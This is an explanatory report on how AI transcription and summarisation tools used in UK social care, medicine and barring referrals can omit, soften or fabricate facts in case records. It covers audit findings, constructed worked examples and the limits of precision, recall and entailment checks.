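# Errors in AI-drafted case records and their effect on later risk judgments

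## How case records are drafted by AI, and what makes a record faithful

A case record is the set of notes, assessments, summaries and reports that an agency keeps on a person or family. In social work, the agency is usually a local council, and the writer is usually the social worker who made the visit or took the call. Hospitals, probation services and housing departments keep similar files. Since about 2023, a growing number of the people who write these records have used a language model, the kind of text-generating software behind ChatGPT, to write the first draft from a recording of the conversation. The draft can omit a fact, soften it, or add something that nobody said. Such errors matter more in case records than in most office paperwork because other people later use the records to decide whether a child or an adult is in danger.

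### Who reads a case record

Social workers look after an unusually wide range of people. *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024) lists older people, children at risk of neglect or abuse, young offenders, refugees, foster carers and people with disabilities, among others. England had 99,191 registered social workers in 2021, most of them council employees. The profession divides roughly into adult care and care for children and families.

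Much of a social worker's job is writing. Research in Practice's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in case recording* (2025), a report for the Department for Education, cites a British Association of Social Workers survey of 350 social workers. They worked an average of 45 hours a week, spending 29 on computer work or paperwork and 11 face to face with children, parents and carers. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that text takes up at least 68% of social workers' time.

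Much of this text is written to inform later decisions. A risk judgment is a decision that depends on how likely someone is to come to harm or cause it, and a child protection case involves a series of them. A teacher reports a worry, and a screening worker at the council decides whether to look into it, relying mostly on the referral and any existing files on the family. (Some American agencies also use a computed score at this point. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, as Wassall and colleagues describe it, uses more than 100 variables from county databases to help hotline staff decide whether to open an investigation.) If the council goes ahead, a social worker visits, writes an assessment and recommends a course of action, which a manager accepts or rejects. Serious cases go to a case conference, where police, teachers, health staff and the family discuss whether the child needs a formal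 protection plan. Many of the professionals at the conference will have read about the home but never visited it, as will the family court judge who decides whether the child should leave it.

AI-drafted documents have already reached the courts. Hilborne (2026), in *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"*, reported a warning that social workers' use of the tools was "impacting the integrity of written documents", with "significant risks" for family justice. Often only one of the people who judge the danger to a child heard the conversation, and that person may soon leave. Research in Practice quotes a 2023 survey of more than 1,200 social workers in which 65% had noticed more experienced colleagues leaving over the previous year.

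### From conversation to file

An AI transcription tool records or receives speech, transcribes it and has a language model draft a note. In medicine it is usually called an ambient scribe. Magic Notes, made by the social enterprise Beam, is a widely used British example. According to Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes*, a transparency record on the government's website since December 2025, adult social care staff record a conversation on a council device. The audio goes to Beam's servers, where Deepgram's speech recognition software turns it into text, with OpenAI's Whisper as a fallback. An OpenAI language model then summarises the text. The social worker checks and edits the summary, then pastes it into Eclipse, the council's case management system, where it informs assessments, care planning and follow-up. The project covers up to 6,000 hours of conversation in a year.

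Information can be lost before any of this software runs, because a microphone does not pick up the smell of a flat, a bruise that nobody mentions, or a child who goes quiet when a stepfather walks in. In *Transcribing trust*, Parker (2025), an associate director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, asks whether notes will come to cover only what people said and leave out their silences, movements and body language. A worker can add such observations afterwards. According to a summary of the institute's interviews with social workers by CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company concerned with rights to care, some had the tool record and summarise, some used it only to record and wrote their own reports, and some never recorded the family but dictated or typed notes later. The last group's records rely on the worker's memory, and there is no recording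 of the visit to check them against.

A single misheard sound in speech recognition can reverse the meaning of a sentence. In the trade publication Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* (2025), a social worker with more than 20 years' experience gave the example of a tool that turned "the family is now a risk" into "the family is not a risk". The worker said a pause, an accent or an internet glitch could cause such an error. The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports that when the London council piloted Magic Notes, staff found misrecognised names, repeated information and problems with background noise. Transcripts were also inaccurate where the audio was poor or the person said little. The tool worked least well for people with low verbal skills or limited mental capacity, whom a council may have particular reason to protect.

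Suppliers and councils tend to answer this worry with an accuracy figure. Kingston hoped for 85% and measured more than 96%, and Beam reports that Newcastle City Council cites 98%. An hour's conversation at 150 words a minute has 9,000 words. If those figures count words, as speech recognition scores usually do, about 180 of the 9,000 would be wrong at 98% accuracy. Most of these errors will be harmless, but the percentage doesn't show whether "now" was one of the wrong words.

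The tool then combines the transcript with a prompt (written instructions to the language model), which usually follows a template with the headings of the council's own form. Camden Council agreed a set of built-in prompts with Beam for its trial. Camden's *Adult Social Care use of BEAM/Magic Notes* says the prompts are meant to extract "relevant parts of the conversation, depending on the nature of the meeting". Somebody therefore decides what is relevant before the conversation takes place. If a woman mentions during a review of her elderly father's care that her husband has started hitting her, the care review template may have no heading for that. Kingston had a mild version of this problem with staff supervision. It needed a second template because managers who supervised team leaders talked about different things from seniors who supervised caseworkers.

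Templates affect wording too. Beam's *Service Definition Document* (2026) offers housing departments templates that match their requirements "even down to the appropriate tone". A measured, neutral tone suits a housing plan, but it can also make a threat sound less serious. Templates can also lead a model to invent content. If the form has a space for the parent's views on the plan, and nobody discussed the plan, the model may write a plausible sentence there instead of "not discussed".

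All three kinds of error can enter when the language model writes the draft. The model produces text a word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the transcript, the instructions and the words it has already produced. Nothing in that procedure by itself ties every sentence to a line of the transcript. A summary has to omit some facts to fit an hour's talk on a page or two, but the model can drop facts that matter or distort others when it rephrases them. Beam offers a citations feature, which councils can switch on for a given template, that places references throughout the summary. These references should help a worker check the sentences in the draft, but they don't mark facts that the draft leaves out.

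Next, the worker reads the draft and signs it off. Newcastle City Council requires practitioners to review the transcript and correct omissions and errors before anything goes into Eclipse, and Kingston's social workers regularly rewrote summaries in their own style and added detail. This step can remove errors from every earlier one, but it can also introduce new ones. Workers may edit by typing a request into a chat box, such as asking for less detail on some point. The model then rewrites text that the worker has already checked, and it may omit or weaken something. Beam's voice agent, Beam Talk, answers residents' calls, asks screening questions, passes urgent safeguarding risks to staff and writes a summary for a staff member to review. That reviewer was not on the call, so they cannot check the summary against their own memory of it.

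The worker copies text from the tool and pastes it into the case file. Anything the worker doesn't copy stays in the tool only temporarily, because Beam deletes Camden's recordings after a month and Newcastle's data within 120 days.

Months later, AI tools may also draft new documents from the file itself. Beam's Reports module lets a worker upload any number of documents, including earlier Magic Notes, emails, photographs and video, and merges them into a first draft of, for example, a Children and Families Assessment. North Yorkshire has built a search tool that answers a social worker's question with a summary from across the case notes and reports. Research in Practice reports that it cut the average search for a safety plan from three minutes to ten seconds. Such tools are appealing because case notes run long and important facts get buried in them. But every summary is a new draft based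 on the earlier notes, and it can lose or soften facts that the first draft kept. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* found that summaries were more likely to omit care needs, or describe them in less serious terms, when the person was a woman than when a man had similar needs.

Losses also compound with each step. If each step kept a random 85% of the facts it received, two steps would keep 72% of the original facts and three steps would keep 61%.

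### Use in UK social care, and the reported benefits

The figures on use come from small surveys and from suppliers, and they count different things. Community Care found in June 2025 that 30% of 861 practitioners used AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% of 713 in September 2024. Parker's 2025 estimate that around a third of social workers use tools with transcription capabilities relies on the same poll, but goes somewhat beyond what the poll measured, which was use of AI of any kind. In spring 2025, researchers working for Social Work England, the profession's regulator, surveyed 155 social workers. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work* reports that 40% of them had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without any such direction.

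*Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that 85 local authorities were using one AI transcription tool in 2025. The total for all tools may be higher. Beam's own figures for its tool, Magic Notes, have risen since. An article that the trade association techUK (2025) published for the company put Magic Notes in more than 100 local authorities, with 50,000 practitioners. Social Enterprise UK gives 65,000 practitioners in over 200 organisations, but these include central government, health and employment services. Suffolk County Council's *Use of AI* states that the council was piloting both Magic Notes and a rival, FormFlow, with Microsoft's Copilot available for general use. Probation officers in England and Wales have their own tool, Justice Transcribe. A case study by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, puts the possible saving at about 450,000 hours of staff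 time a year, as Scottish Legal News reported in *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time*.

CASCAIDr reports that some councils bar AI tools from statutory assessments, decisions about mental capacity and safeguarding work, while others permit them there if the person consents and the worker reviews the output. On 20 November 2026, the government issued its first guidance for both children's and adults' social care, the Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, which is non-statutory and applies to England.

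Councils most often report that AI drafting saves time. In Swindon's adult social care pilot, administrative time fell by 63% and the time needed to write up an assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). Kingston's social workers reported savings of 50 to 60% on case notes and assessments. Kent piloted Magic Notes with 29 practitioners, found an average saving of seven hours a week, and now has more than 1,000 staff using it. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a trial with 20 staff in which practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week and 95% wanted to keep the tool. Workers with dyslexia or visual impairments found it made their job more accessible. Some practitioners also say they listen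 better when they are not taking notes.

The pilots are small and rely on staff reports of their own time, but their results agree well enough that the savings are probably real. It is harder to say how large the savings are once checking is counted. Users told Research in Practice that time moves from typing to quality assurance, and since social workers already work well beyond their contracted hours, some of the gain may only shorten an overlong week. In Swindon, the assessment conversation itself shrank from an hour and a half to 30 minutes. This could reflect efficiency, or it could mean that people said less, and the timings alone cannot show which.

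These figures also don't measure how much of what people said made it into the notes. Kingston's accuracy figure comes closest, but it covers only the transcript, not the summary. Nor do the figures include a comparison with human note-taking. Kingston's workers traditionally took minimal notes during visits and wrote them up later, which must also lose facts, and Parker acknowledges that a tool's notes may be as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. Comparing them requires a definition of a good note that applies to both.

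### Faithfulness, and how it differs from truth

Faithfulness is how well a draft agrees with its source, both in what it says and in what it leaves out. The source is the conversation, recording, transcript or file of documents that the draft is meant to represent.

A draft can be unfaithful to its source in three ways. An omission is a fact that the source establishes but the draft leaves out. Softened wording mentions a fact but makes it sound less severe, certain or direct, as when "he punched me" becomes "there was a physical altercation". A fabricated detail is a statement that nothing in the source supports.

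A summary can be faithful to its source and still be false. In the earlier example of the misheard sentence, the grandmother says that the family is now a risk, the transcript has "not a risk", and the language model writes that she does not regard the family as a risk. That summary is faithful to the transcript, but compared with what the grandmother said, it contains both a fabricated detail and an omission, because it adds a view she does not hold and leaves out the one she does. An evaluation that compares summaries only with transcripts will not detect this error. Similarly, a report built from old case notes can be faithful to every page in the file and still repeat a mistake from the first visit.

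People also say false things to social workers. If a father says he has stopped drinking and he has not, the faithful note is "father said he has stopped drinking". Without "father said", his claim reads as the agency's own finding, and a later reader may have no way to tell that it came only from him.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez et al., 2020), a study of machine-written summaries of news articles, draws a related distinction between two kinds of unfaithful content. Intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when a mother who left her partner in May is recorded as leaving him in March. Extrinsic hallucination adds something the source neither supports nor rules out, such as a weekly visit from a nurse whom nobody mentioned. An extrinsic addition can happen to be true, but in a case record it is still a fabricated detail, because the next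 reader will assume that somebody in the conversation mentioned it.

Contradictions are also easier to prove than unsupported statements, because a checker needs to find only one conflicting passage rather than search the whole source to confirm that support is missing. Both categories cover only what a summary contains, so a note that left out every worrying thing a mother said but was otherwise accurate would contain no hallucinations of either kind.

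### Two measures, and a constructed home visit

For this reason researchers usually need two numbers. Precision covers what the draft says, and recall covers what it keeps:

precision = supported statements ÷ all statements in the draft

recall = source facts kept ÷ all source facts

Suppose a social worker visits a mother with a six-year-old son and a baby, and the recording establishes 20 facts. Sixteen are ordinary, such as the boy's good school attendance, the baby's up-to-date vaccinations, the food in the fridge and the landlord's repair of the boiler. The other four bear on risk. The mother's former partner slept at the flat twice last week, although the family's safety plan requires him to stay away. During an argument on one of those nights, he grabbed her by the throat. The boy hides in a wardrobe when the man comes round. The mother has stopped answering calls from her domestic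 abuse worker.

The tool drafts a note of 18 statements. Sixteen give the ordinary facts correctly. One reads "Mother reported an argument with her former partner." The last is "Mother has agreed to attend a parenting course", which nobody mentioned. The note omits the overnight stays, the wardrobe and the unanswered calls.

The recording supports 17 of the draft's 18 statements, so precision is 94%. The draft keeps 17 of the 20 facts, if we generously count the argument as kept, so recall is 85%. A manager comparing products would probably be satisfied with either number. But the draft keeps only one of the four facts that bear on risk, so recall of risk facts is 25%.

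Even that recall figure overstates what the draft kept, because the one surviving risk fact was softened. He grabbed her by the throat, but the draft mentions only an argument. A lenient check, which requires only some mention of the incident, counts the fact as kept. Under a strict check, which requires the draft to convey that he grabbed her by the throat, recall of risk facts drops to zero. Precision stays at 94% under both checks because the couple did have an argument, and precision doesn't penalize softened wording that the source supports.

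Suppose a second tool uses the same recording and adds the same false detail about the parenting course, but omits three ordinary facts, including the boiler, and reports all four risk facts without softening them.

| | First draft, lenient check | First draft, strict check | Second draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 17/18 = 94% | 17/18 = 94% | 17/18 = 94% |
| Recall | 17/20 = 85% | 16/20 = 80% | 17/20 = 85% |
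| Recall of risk facts | 1/4 = 25% | 0/4 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% |

The two drafts tie on both standard measures under the lenient check. But a manager who reads the first draft will read about a well-run household, a quarrel and a cooperative mother, and may well close the case. The second draft would make that very hard to justify. A consequential error is one that would change a later risk judgment, with everything else unchanged. Leaving out the wardrobe is a good candidate, unlike leaving out the boiler. The errors in the first draft also all produce false reassurance, meaning that they make the situation look safer than the source shows; a false alarm is the opposite. The invented parenting course is one of these errors, although in the precision score it is just one bad statement in 18, the same as a wrong date for the boiler repair.

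Both measures also depend on how the checker divides the conversation into facts. If the checker splits each of the 16 ordinary facts in two ("there is milk in the fridge", "there are vegetables in the fridge") and treats the draft's statements the same way, the recording contains 36 facts, of which the first draft keeps 33. Its recall rises from 85% to 92% and its precision from 94% to 97%, although the note is unchanged. Recall of risk facts stays at 25%, but somebody has to decide beforehand which facts count as risk facts, and two experienced social workers might not choose the same ones.

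## Omissions: what a draft leaves out

Every summary leaves things out. An omission is an error only if a later reader needed the fact for a decision that the record exists to inform, and no reader needs the boiler repair from the home visit above. *For the record*, a review of voice software in dentistry and wider healthcare, similarly distinguishes transcription, which can aim at fidelity alone, from writing a record, which requires judgment about "what can safely be omitted".

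That judgment is difficult because whoever leaves the fact out rarely knows who will read the record later or what they will have to decide.

### Facts that look safe to leave out

Suppose a social worker asks a mother who else lives in the flat, and she answers, "No one else lives here." The draft reads "Mother lives with her two children." That is a fair summary at the time, but three months later a neighbour reports a man living at the flat, and the manager who opens the file wants to know whether anyone asked about him. If the note includes the denial, the manager knows that the mother hid the man or that he moved in afterwards. If it doesn't, the question may never have been asked. Doctors call such a denial a pertinent negative, and these are also left out of medical notes. *One note in three*, an audit by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), describes a consultation in which the doctor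 asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the AI-drafted note recorded a prescription and nothing about allergies.

A child's silence is an even harder case, because the recording may not capture it. If a worker asks a boy how he gets on with his mother's boyfriend, and he looks at the door until she changes the subject, the transcript has only her question and her next remark, about football. A draft based on that transcript can match it completely and still omit perhaps the most important thing that happened during the visit. A camera could recover some of this. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a tool that used video as well as sound and omitted only 10 of 2,160 items from simulated medication histories, but the name on a medicine box is much easier to capture than the meaning of a child's glance.

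Missed appointments are usually recorded in the file. A summary of two years of notes can reasonably leave out a single health visitor's entry that reads "no reply at door". But if the file has seven such entries from four professionals, the pattern is itself a fact about the family, and it appears on no single page. A tool that drops each entry as minor will drop all seven. Someone checking the draft against a list of facts taken from the pages one at a time may not notice, because the list includes the seven minor entries but not the pattern.

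A draft may also leave out a fact that somebody mentions only once, in passing. A grandmother talking about school shoes remarks that her son "is back on the tablets" and returns to the shoes. Nothing in the nine-thousand-word transcript marks this as important. The remark is a few words long, nobody follows it up, and the template may have no heading for it. A worker who knows that the son's last relapse ended with his baby in hospital would write it down first. The Alberta Medical Association similarly warns Canadian doctors that AI scribes sometimes leave out key details, particularly in complex cases.

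In each example, somebody who knows the case would want the fact, but somebody who doesn't might accept its omission, which helps explain why graders disagree about which omissions matter. For a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox and colleagues had two leading language models grade the importance of the same details from medical consultations. The models' agreement was 0.18 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.66, but that run also used a different pair of models and a different set of details. Human experts do not clearly agree more than the models do. Fox and colleagues cite work by Henry Bergman and colleagues in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a similar scale.

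### Counting omissions in medical notes

Most of the counts come from medicine, where three audits put omissions at 54% to 86% of all errors.

Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, turned recordings of 11 real outpatient appointments into scripts. A medical resident read the doctor's part and a researcher read the patient's while one of two commercial AI scribes was running. The residents then checked the 44 draft notes and found 127 errors across 31 of them.

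In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 the transcripts of 14 acted consultations, three times each, with a one-line request for a note. Two clinical experts had listed the facts that a good note of each consultation should contain, and raters marked each fact as present, missing or wrong. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach on five scribe products between December 2024 and February 2025. It reused the 14 consultations and fact lists from the ChatGPT study, so the two results are not independent.

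The audit by Fox and colleagues, published in August 2026, is much larger and produced a very different figure. They put 142 acted or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. A language model searched the 565 resulting notes twelve times, once for each of eleven kinds of error and once for any other kind. They then instructed two models to refute each candidate error if they defensibly could. Of the 5,898 candidates, 618 survived this check.

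Those consultations were all staged, whereas *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) examines notes from ordinary work. In the study, 31 physicians rated 356 of the 7,545 notes that an AI scribe had drafted for them over two months. Medical Economics (2026) reports that 94.7% of the rated notes had no significant errors, but that omissions were more common than invented content, which appeared in 11.5%.

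| | Notes | Who found the errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 44 | Residents who had read the doctor's part | 83% of one product's errors, 54% of the other's |
| Kernberg and colleagues | 42 | Raters with a list of key facts | 86.3% of errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | 70 | Raters with a list of key facts | 76.3% of errors |
| Fox and colleagues | 565 | Language models, under a strict standard | 23.1% of errors |
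| Taylor and colleagues | 356 | Physicians rating their own drafts | Present in 18% of notes |

Much of the difference probably comes from how reviewers looked for omissions. Checking a draft against a list of key facts counts every missing fact as an error, which raises the number of omissions found. The residents in the first audit had no such list. As Biro and colleagues point out, a reader can recognise a wrong statement on the page but has to remember a missing one, so their residents may well have overlooked some omissions.

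The strict standard explains part of the low figure from Fox and colleagues. Their panel accepted 32% of candidate errors about doses and measurements, which a model can check directly, but only 6% of candidate omissions. A model then reviewed 40 of the rejected omissions to find out why the panel had rejected them. The panel had rejected 17 as unimportant, nine as unnecessary in that kind of note, and ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The reviewing model classed three as real omissions that the panel had wrongly rejected, and the last concerned something that was never in the transcript. Most of these rejections were judgments about what a note can reasonably leave out, and a different panel could have judged differently. Two clinicians looked at 13 candidates of various kinds that the panel had rated important but still rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine errors.

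Fox and colleagues also told one of their models to review a sample of candidates leniently, as a colleague might before signing a note, and the share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. They conclude that differences in method alone could produce the spread between published audits. Their experiment supports this well for the number of errors, but less well for the share that are omissions, which rose only from 22% to 28%. The design of the search seems to explain that share better, because only one of their eleven targeted searches looked for omissions, and it supplied 22% of the candidates.

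The share of a tool's errors that are omissions is a poor guide to how much the tool leaves out. In the audit by Anderson and colleagues, platform E omitted 34.1% of the key facts, about two and a half times platform A's 13.3%. Yet omissions made up a smaller share of platform E's errors (about 74%, compared with 80% for platform A) because platform E also made many more errors of other kinds.

Overall quality scores can hide omissions too. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six scribes for primary care and found deleted words or omissions in the output of all six, but rated every product's notes good or excellent.

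The share of notes with at least one omission is a more stable measure. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% that Taylor's physicians reported, despite the very different methods. Both figures are probably underestimates, because Fox's panel was strict and Taylor's study relied on busy doctors. Anderson and colleagues thought 13 errors could cause severe harm or death, and nine of these involved an omission. For example, two platforms left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy, and another left out the lethargy of a patient in a diabetic emergency.

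### From the clinic to the home visit

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for social work. The LSE comparison of summaries about women and men, mentioned earlier, comes closest, but it measured the difference between the two groups, not how much the summaries left out overall.

The medical percentages don't apply to family assessments. Medicine has fairly settled conventions about what belongs in a note, so two experts can list the key facts of a pneumonia case without much argument. Family assessments have no such conventions, so a count of omissions would depend even more on who wrote the list.

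The general problem probably carries over to social work records, and it may be worse there. In Kernberg and colleagues' study, ChatGPT-4 did best on measurements, examination findings and test results, with a median of 87% of key facts correct. The median was 64% for the history of the illness, which patients tell in their own words. Most of a social work record is history in this sense: who said what to whom, in what order, and what had happened before. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* offers some further support. Psychologists gave AI notes lower marks for succinctness than physicians did, possibly because concise summaries cut the psychosocial context and narrative detail that psychologists want to keep. The sample was small and the explanation is the researchers' guess, but social workers would have the same reason to object.

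There are two reasons not to read these findings too gloomily. ChatGPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would keep more, although the notes in the 2026 audit came from products on sale this summer and still had omissions. Human notes are also incomplete. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the 53 British notes, missing facts made up 56% of all discrepancies. If social workers' notes are similar, an AI draft could omit many facts and still be no worse than the notes it replaces. But it might omit different facts. A tired worker who forgets half of a visit will usually remember what frightened her, while an AI draft might leave that out.

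### How facts get lost

Interpreters sometimes leave out facts before the language model runs. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made 20 errors, nine of them omissions. Six of the omissions carried through to one scribe's notes and seven to the other's. The numbers are very small, but the result matters for families who speak to their social worker through an interpreter. The worker hears only the interpreter's version, so she can't restore the missing fact from memory.

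Length limits also cause omissions. Platform E's notes averaged 271 words, against 446 to 516 for the other four products, and left out far more than any of the others. Brevity may not fully explain this. Platform E was the only free product in the test and also added more false content, so it may have been a weaker tool. Still, a length limit forces omissions however good the model is. If each fact takes 15 words, a 271-word note has room for 18 facts, and a home visit can easily produce 60.

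A template with no place for a fact causes losses that recur from note to note. One of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited kept dropping diagnoses that the doctor had stated aloud. In one consultation the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note contained the advice that follows from that diagnosis but not the diagnosis. The same thing happened in 22 consultations, under both of the templates they tried, and never with the other two products. They put it down to the product's note format. The social work equivalent would be a form with headings for needs, services and goals but none for the worker's reasons for concern. A plan to visit every week would survive, and the next worker would have no idea why anyone thought weekly visits necessary. (The audited notes were free text, so nobody yet knows how often facts disappear between a conversation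 and a form made of tick boxes and drop-down lists.)

Readers can also miss a fact because it is recorded under a heading they don't check. A case conference that reads only the risk section would miss a threat recorded under "housing". To build test cases, Fox and colleagues removed the main statement of a fact from notes that mentioned it twice. In 55 of 61 cases, the remaining mention was under a different heading. The same problem applies to the ten omissions that their panel rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere.

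Long inputs seem to make omissions more likely. Kernberg and colleagues found that the longer the transcript, and the more key facts it held, the smaller the share of those facts ChatGPT-4 reported correctly in all three notes. With only 14 consultations, the correlation was borderline (P = .05). The consultations averaged about 13 minutes, whereas a home visit may last an hour and a family's file may run to hundreds of pages. Part of the reason may be that models of that period used material in the middle of a long input less reliably than material near the start or end. None of the audits reports where in the conversation the missing facts came up, so they cannot show whether this weakness affects case notes or whether newer models still have it.

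Omissions also depend partly on chance, because a model usually chooses its words with some randomness and the same transcript can produce different notes. When Kernberg and colleagues ran each transcript three times, 53% of the key facts were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% in only one or two. Anderson and colleagues found similar variation between products, with 36% of the facts correct on all five platforms and only 4% correct on none. Because one tool's omissions vary from run to run, even a worker who has used it for a year cannot tell from past omissions exactly what to look for in the next draft.

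### The summary tool for barring referrals

A transcript is usually short enough for a model to receive in full. A large file of documents may not be, so many tools search the file first and pass the model only the passages the search returns. If the search doesn't return a page, the model cannot summarise it.

The Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS), a British government body, keeps the lists of people barred from working with children or vulnerable adults. Its caseworkers have had a tool of this kind since this autumn. In October 2026 the service described it in a public transparency record, which the newsletter article *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes at length. Almost 110,000 people are on the lists, and the service added 6,431 last year. Cases arrive as referrals, many from employers, who commit an offence if, without good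 reason, they fail to make one.

The tool reads the evidence in a referral and produces a PDF of key information, with a citation to the source document for each point. The PDF is attached to the case when a caseworker first opens it. The tool uses three models, all hosted on Amazon's Bedrock platform. Amazon's Titan Embedding v2 handles the search, Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B writes captions for images, and OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which anyone can download, writes the text.

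Two automated checks follow. One tests whether each response follows logically from the available evidence. The other, which Amazon calls contextual grounding, tests whether the answers "remain anchored to the retrieval context", meaning the passages that the search returned. It does not check the answers against the full referral.

Suppose a school dismisses a teaching assistant and then refers him, sending 80 pages. Most concern lateness and an argument with a colleague, but page 63 is a photograph of a handwritten note in which a pupil describes messages he sent her at night. Search tools of this type usually convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They do the same for a question such as "What harm does the referral allege?" and return the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If page 63 is captioned "handwritten note on lined paper", the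 caption is accurate but has little to do with harm, so the search doesn't return the page.

Say the file holds 40 facts that bear on the decision, the returned passages contain 36 of them, and the summary keeps 34. Then:

precision = 34 ÷ 34 = 100%

recall against the returned passages = 34 ÷ 36 = 94%

recall against the whole file = 34 ÷ 40 = 85%

The summary passes the grounding check, which concerns the first figure. It also passes the logic check, because everything in it follows from the passages, and every citation opens the right document. But the summary omits six facts, including the pupil's note, and neither check compares it with page 63. Adding another model to look for gaps might not help much, since Fox and colleagues found that models do little better than chance when asked whether anything is missing.

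A page like that can determine whether the case continues. According to the DBS's published guide to its decisions, the first stage establishes whether a case falls within its legal powers. There must be evidence of harmful conduct or a risk of harm, and evidence that the person has worked, works or might in future work in a role that the law covers. A referral that appears to concern only lateness would not meet the first condition.

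According to the record, a triage team of about 16 handles about 1,200 cases a month, or 75 per person, which is three or four every working day. If 1% of the summaries left out a decisive page, 12 cases a month would be affected. The service tested the tool on fabricated data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and then on about 140 real cases. The training cases were an easy test of the search because it can miss more in files longer than 60 pages. The real cases are a better test, but they amount to about 12% of one month's referrals, and the service has published no accuracy figure from them. The figure needed is the number of relevant facts in those files that the summaries left out.

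The main safeguard is the caseworker. According to the record, triage staff still review the evidence and make every decision themselves. If they read all 80 pages, one of them will see the pupil's note. Illingworth doubts that this will last. The record lists over-reliance on the summaries as a risk, and its remedies are training, guidance, compulsory review of the source material, management oversight and quality checks. Most of these amount to telling people to rely on the tool less. The worry is fair, but caseworkers who read three or four files a day without a summary must overlook pages too, and a good summary could lead them to one they would have skimmed. The service has published no comparison of decisions made with and without the tool, so nobody outside it can tell which effect is larger.

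Before the service bars anyone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, so a person whom the summary wrongly accuses can object. But if a case closes at triage because the summary left out a page, the teaching assistant has no reason to complain, and the pupil will probably never learn that her note was in the file.

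## Softened wording: when the fact survives but its weight does not

Suppose the search in the barring case had returned page 63, and the model had written, "A pupil raised concerns about online contact with a member of staff." A count of omissions would find nothing missing, because the summary includes the pupil's note. But the pupil had described messages that the teaching assistant sent her at night, and a caseworker who reads about "concerns" and "online contact" might imagine a dispute over a homework group.

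### Severity, certainty and agency

The most obvious loss is severity. In the draft, a boy's statement that "Dad hit me" becomes "Father can be firm with him," and a mother leaving a baby alone overnight becomes "some lapses in supervision."

Certainty covers how sure the speaker was and how they knew. If a neighbour says "I saw him drag her up the stairs" and the draft reads "There were concerns about his treatment of her", the next reader can't tell that there is an eyewitness, because the concerns could have come from someone who had only heard a rumour.

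Softened wording can remove agency, or who did it, as when "He broke her arm" becomes "an injury occurred". *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) lists four constructions, taken from earlier research on news reports of police killings, that hide or play down who was responsible. Here is roughly how they would apply to the broken arm. The passive ("her arm was broken by her partner") keeps the man but moves him to the end. A shorter passive ("her arm was broken") drops him. A noun phrase ("an incident involving an arm injury") also makes the event vague, and an intransitive verb ("her arm broke") makes it seem that nobody caused the break. Only the first construction identifies the person a case conference would need to keep away from the flat.

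The reverse error is hardening, where a tentative remark becomes a firm finding. A boy says "I think Dad maybe pushed her, I was upstairs", and the draft reads "Child disclosed that his father pushed his mother." The draft omits his doubt and the fact that he was upstairs.

Softened wording makes a family look safer when the fact is worrying, and more dangerous when the fact is reassuring. Hardened wording does the opposite.

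| | Worrying fact | Reassuring fact |
|---|---|---|
| Softened | "He strangled her" becomes "they argued": false reassurance | "Gran sleeps there every night" becomes "some family support": false alarm |
| Hardened | "He might have been drinking" becomes "he was drunk": false alarm | "He'll probably stay away" becomes "he has agreed to stay away": false reassurance |

### Why a logical check accepts it

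Many automatic checks of summaries test whether the source implies each sentence of the draft. If he broke her arm, then an injury did occur. If she saw him hit the boy, then there are grounds for concern. The stronger statement implies the weaker one, so the softened sentence passes and counts as supported in a precision score. A hardened sentence should fail, because "he may have pushed her" does not imply "he pushed her". ("Firm with him" is a less tidy case. Hitting a child doesn't strictly imply firmness, but a lenient checker could easily accept it as a paraphrase.)

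Readers take more from a sentence than it logically implies. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect speakers to give as much relevant information as the occasion calls for, which is why "some of the guests have left" suggests that others are still there. If a record describes an assault only as "there was an argument", a manager will assume that the worker would have written "assault" if there had been one. The manager will then wrongly conclude that there was no assault, even though the sentence is true.

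Reversing the check to test whether the summary implies the original would catch this, since "an injury occurred" does not imply "he broke her arm". But every summary fails the reversed check somewhere, because it leaves details out. The check would also flag "the boiler works" for omitting that the landlord repaired it.

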